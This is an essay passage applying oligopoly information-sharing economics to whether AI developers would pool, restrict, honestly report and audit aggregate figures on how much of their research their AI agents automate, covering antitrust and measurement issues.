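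### When do competitors gain by sharing?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether rivals gain by sharing what they know, even if they don't collude. The answer depends on what the information is about and how the firms compete:

| | Information about demand that all the firms face | Information about each firm's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose how much to produce | Keep it secret | Share it |
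| Firms choose their prices | Share it | Keep it secret |

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, derived the results about demand for two firms whose products are substitutes. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that firms choosing their output would keep information about demand secret. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that the results reverse when the information is about private costs. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that firms choosing their output would keep demand information secret but share information about their private costs.

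An invented example shows why sharing cost figures can be profitable. Two developers sell the same AI service. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit that either of them sells. Developer 2's cost is $25 a unit. Developer 1's cost is $10 a unit if its agents speed up its research well and $40 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

If Developer 1 keeps its cost secret, Developer 2 sells 25 units whether that cost is low or high. Developer 1 then earns $1,056 when its cost is low and $306 when it is high, an average of $681. If Developer 1 reveals its cost, Developer 2 sells 20 units when that cost is low and 30 when it is high. Developer 1 then earns $1,225 or $225, an average of $725. It gains because Developer 2 sells less when extra sales are most profitable for Developer 1. Developer 2's average profit also rises, from $625 to $650, but customers are slightly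 worse off.

The effect is reversed when firms compete on price. If a rival learns that your costs are low, it cuts its price and takes customers from you when you would earn the most from each one. If it learns that your costs are high, it raises its price, and you gain customers when you earn little from each one.

A pool would be easiest to set up before the developers know who is ahead, and by late 2026 some of them probably have a good idea. In the example, Developer 1 gains on average if it commits to disclosure before it knows its cost. Once it knows, it wants to disclose a low cost but would rather hide a high one, if its rival infers nothing from its silence. Darrough (1993) analyzes both committing in advance and disclosing voluntarily later.

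A speedup figure combines both kinds of information. It depends partly on the developer's own software, staff and computing power, which resemble private costs. It also depends on how good current AI agents are at research, which affects every developer's prospects, much as demand does.

Raith (1996) built a general model that covers nearly all the earlier ones. As Currarini and Feri explain, it separates two effects of disclosure. Letting rivals learn about your own position raises your expected profit. Helping them learn about their own prospects also helps you if your actions and theirs reinforce each other, as price rises do, but hurts you if they crowd each other out, as extra output does. (Price competition with private costs does not fit this model.)

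Averaging speedup figures hides each developer's position, but rivals can still learn about their own prospects from the average. Pooling may therefore remove the benefit a strong developer would get from disclosure without removing the harm.

Firms can still gain from pooling information about shared conditions, because each member learns from the others. According to Currarini and Feri, they gain if an extra unit from a rival lowers a firm's price by less than 2/(*n* + 1) of the amount that an extra unit of its own does, where *n* is the number of firms. The threshold is two thirds for two firms and one third for five. Five developers would meet this condition if customers saw their models as quite different, but not if they saw them as interchangeable.

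These models fit a research race poorly. In Raith's model, when a firm's action encourages its rivals to do the same, it also benefits them, as when a firm raises its prices. In a race, a rival's extra effort may push you to work harder and still leave you worse off. The models also cover only one round of competition, whereas a developer that learns what is achievable may catch up and stay level for years. They are more useful for identifying what matters, such as whether rivals learn about you or about themselves, than for predicting whether developers would profit from a pool.

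### Who would join?

If anyone can read the report, a developer has little commercial reason to contribute. If A leaves and the pool continues without it, the published average is 45%, the same figure A could have calculated as a member. A learns the same thing without revealing anything about itself.

Vives (1990) found in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare* that giving everyone access to the pooled information removes the incentive to share, while limiting access to contributors preserves it. That model assumes no single firm can affect the whole market, which is unrealistic for frontier AI. Kirby (1988) reached a similar conclusion for small groups of firms in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*. If pooling information about demand makes all the firms better off and only contributors see the result, none of them gains by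 leaving. In Kirby's model, pooling benefits them all when costs rise steeply as a firm expands, because misjudging demand is then expensive.

However, trade associations do not usually restrict access to the results. Kirby surveyed 64 associations and found that 24 ran information exchanges, eight of which gave the results only to participants.

Even a contributor-only pool might not attract the leader. E would learn that the other four average 34%, which would help it judge its lead but give it nothing to copy, while the others would learn that much more automation is possible. E also couldn't use the average to prove to recruits or investors that it was ahead, as it could by publishing its own figure. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to be willing to report one measure of progress, the fall in computing power needed for a given performance, and lagging ones to hesitate. They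 think an industry average would make this measure less sensitive, which should reassure the laggards.

If E stayed out, the average would be 34%, and the pool would be less informative. D would then be its fastest member and have the same reason to leave. A pool that lost its fastest members would falsely reassure the public.

E might still join if its agents were behind on some kinds of task, or if it expected another developer to overtake it within a few years. It might also want to know whether its lead was large enough to let it spend more time on safety, or hope that taking part would make stricter regulation less likely.

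Some developers might prefer a smaller, private exchange. Currarini and Feri found that firms can gain by sharing information about demand in pairs, even when their products are identical. This information can help them predict how firms outside the exchange will behave, while those firms learn nothing in return. The gain grows with the number of firms outside. The arrangement that suits two or three developers best could therefore also raise the most legal concern and give the public the least information.

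### Does restricting access create a new antitrust problem?

The credit register case *Asnef-Equifax* suggests that a pool open only to contributors could raise concerns under EU law by putting smaller developers at a disadvantage. A startup deciding whether to build its own research agents would benefit from knowing what the leaders' agents achieve. If the leaders shared this information only with each other, they could avoid failed projects that the startup would still pay for.

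The harm would probably be modest if the pool shared one average and companies such as OpenAI kept publishing their own rates. It would be greater if members received detailed results by type of task. Letting any AI developer join would reduce the harm, but a startup with few research tasks might not have a meaningful figure to contribute.

US law does not prohibit every service that shares data only with the companies that contribute it. The Agri Stats settlement allows such a service for some technical measures, though these matter less to competition than automation rates do. Developers that pooled their figures privately would also lose the legal advantage of publishing to everyone at once.

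A pool could discourage freeloading without restricting access if it published only when all five developers contributed. Developer A would then have to choose between contributing and having no report. The public would see the result at the same time as the members. But any developer could stop publication by leaving, and E might do so. The rule would also make each contribution explicitly conditional on the others, making it easier to prove that the developers had an agreement. That agreement would be less likely to harm competition than one to share the results privately, but it would still need a legal review.

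If voluntary pooling fails, a government can require reports. Kirby suggests this is one reason government agencies, rather than trade associations, often produce industry statistics. Darrough found that when firms compete on output and have information about demand, mandatory disclosure might benefit both the firms and their customers, even though the firms would not commit to it on their own.

### Would developers report honestly?

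Most of these models assume firms tell the truth. In the two-developer example, suppose Developer 1 has a cost of $40 but claims $10. If Developer 2 believes this and cuts its sales to 20 units, Developer 1 earns $400 instead of $225. Developer 2 can foresee this incentive to lie, so it has no reason to believe an unverified claim.

Developer 1 could make its claim credible by paying a fee whenever it reports a low cost. The fee would have to be at least $175 to remove the gain from lying. If its cost really were low, Developer 1 would be willing to pay that much, because being believed is worth $325 to it. But it would pay the fee half the time, or about $88 on average, while honest disclosure raises its average profit by only $44. It would therefore earn more by keeping its cost secret. In other markets, the gain from sharing can exceed the cost of proving honesty.

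Kirby points out that a single firm can hardly distort an aggregate, which may make lying less worthwhile. In a pool of five, a developer that understates its rate by 10 points lowers the average by only 2. But this protection fails if all the developers have the same reason to lie. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention. If all five understated their rates by 10 points, the average would be 10 points too low.

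Pooling may make understatement more likely than exaggeration. A developer that publishes its own figure can exaggerate it to impress investors. A pool hides individual figures, which removes that motive, but the fear of regulation still gives developers a reason to understate. If they understated more as new rules came closer, the pool would be least reliable when governments most needed it. For example, the reported average could stay at 40% while the true average rose to 50%.

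Limiting access to contributors doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can also gain access by submitting a false figure. If A reports zero instead of 20%, the average falls to 36%. A knows what it reported, so it can still calculate that the others average 45%, while they get a misleading result.

### Can honest figures still produce a meaningless average?

Two developers with equally good agents can report very different completion rates if they delegate different work. Suppose that agents at both companies complete 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve writing model-serving code, the rates OpenAI reported for October. If monitoring makes up 80% of one developer's tasks and 20% of the other's, their overall rates are 68% and 36%. The average of 52% would rise if monitoring became a larger share of either developer's tasks, even if no agent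 had improved.

The organizer could fix this by giving each type of task the same weight for every developer. With equal weights, both developers would score 52%. But developers would then have to measure success separately for each type of task. The Epoch AI classification that OpenAI used in September divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Five developers would supply 30 rates instead of five, and the organizer could see where each developer was weak. Some of the rates might also rest on only a few tasks, since OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning.

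Developers could instead apply the published weights themselves and send only their final scores. That would reveal less, but mistakes would be harder for the organizer to spot. Developers reporting AI spending per person would also need to agree on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI includes some people who build infrastructure or manage projects in its count, and a company with a narrower definition could report a very different median for the same use of AI. Chan and colleagues warn that without standard methods, combined figures could mislead, especially when they depend on subjective judgments.

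Agreeing on common definitions would do developers relatively little commercial harm, since it reveals no results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that AI companies adopt standard formats for measuring research automation now, even if they keep the data private, so that they can later share the measures or aggregates securely with regulators and trusted evaluators.

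Audits require much more disclosure. To check a reported rate of 46%, an auditor could examine a random sample of tasks and decide independently whether the agents had completed each one. With 100 tasks, the auditor's estimate would typically be off by about 5 points, and with 400 tasks by about 2.5. Checking 400 tasks from each of five developers would mean reading 2,000 task records. These could contain code, experimental results and ideas for future models, which are far more sensitive than the figure the developers were trying to protect.

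A trade association would also find it hard to insist on such access. Genesove and Mullin note that an association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit its divisions. The members could agree to penalize false reports, but a contract between competitors that punishes one of them could raise its own antitrust concerns.

An evaluator already working inside a developer could examine the records there and tell the organizer only whether the figure was accurate to within an agreed margin. This would keep the records out of the pool, but it would require trusting several evaluators to apply the same standard. A yearly audit of a few hundred tasks would probably be worthwhile if governments planned to act on the average, but not if the average served only as general background. The organizer would also need to decide in advance how to handle a failed audit,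 because leaving out one developer's figure could reveal who had failed, and including it would make the average wrong.
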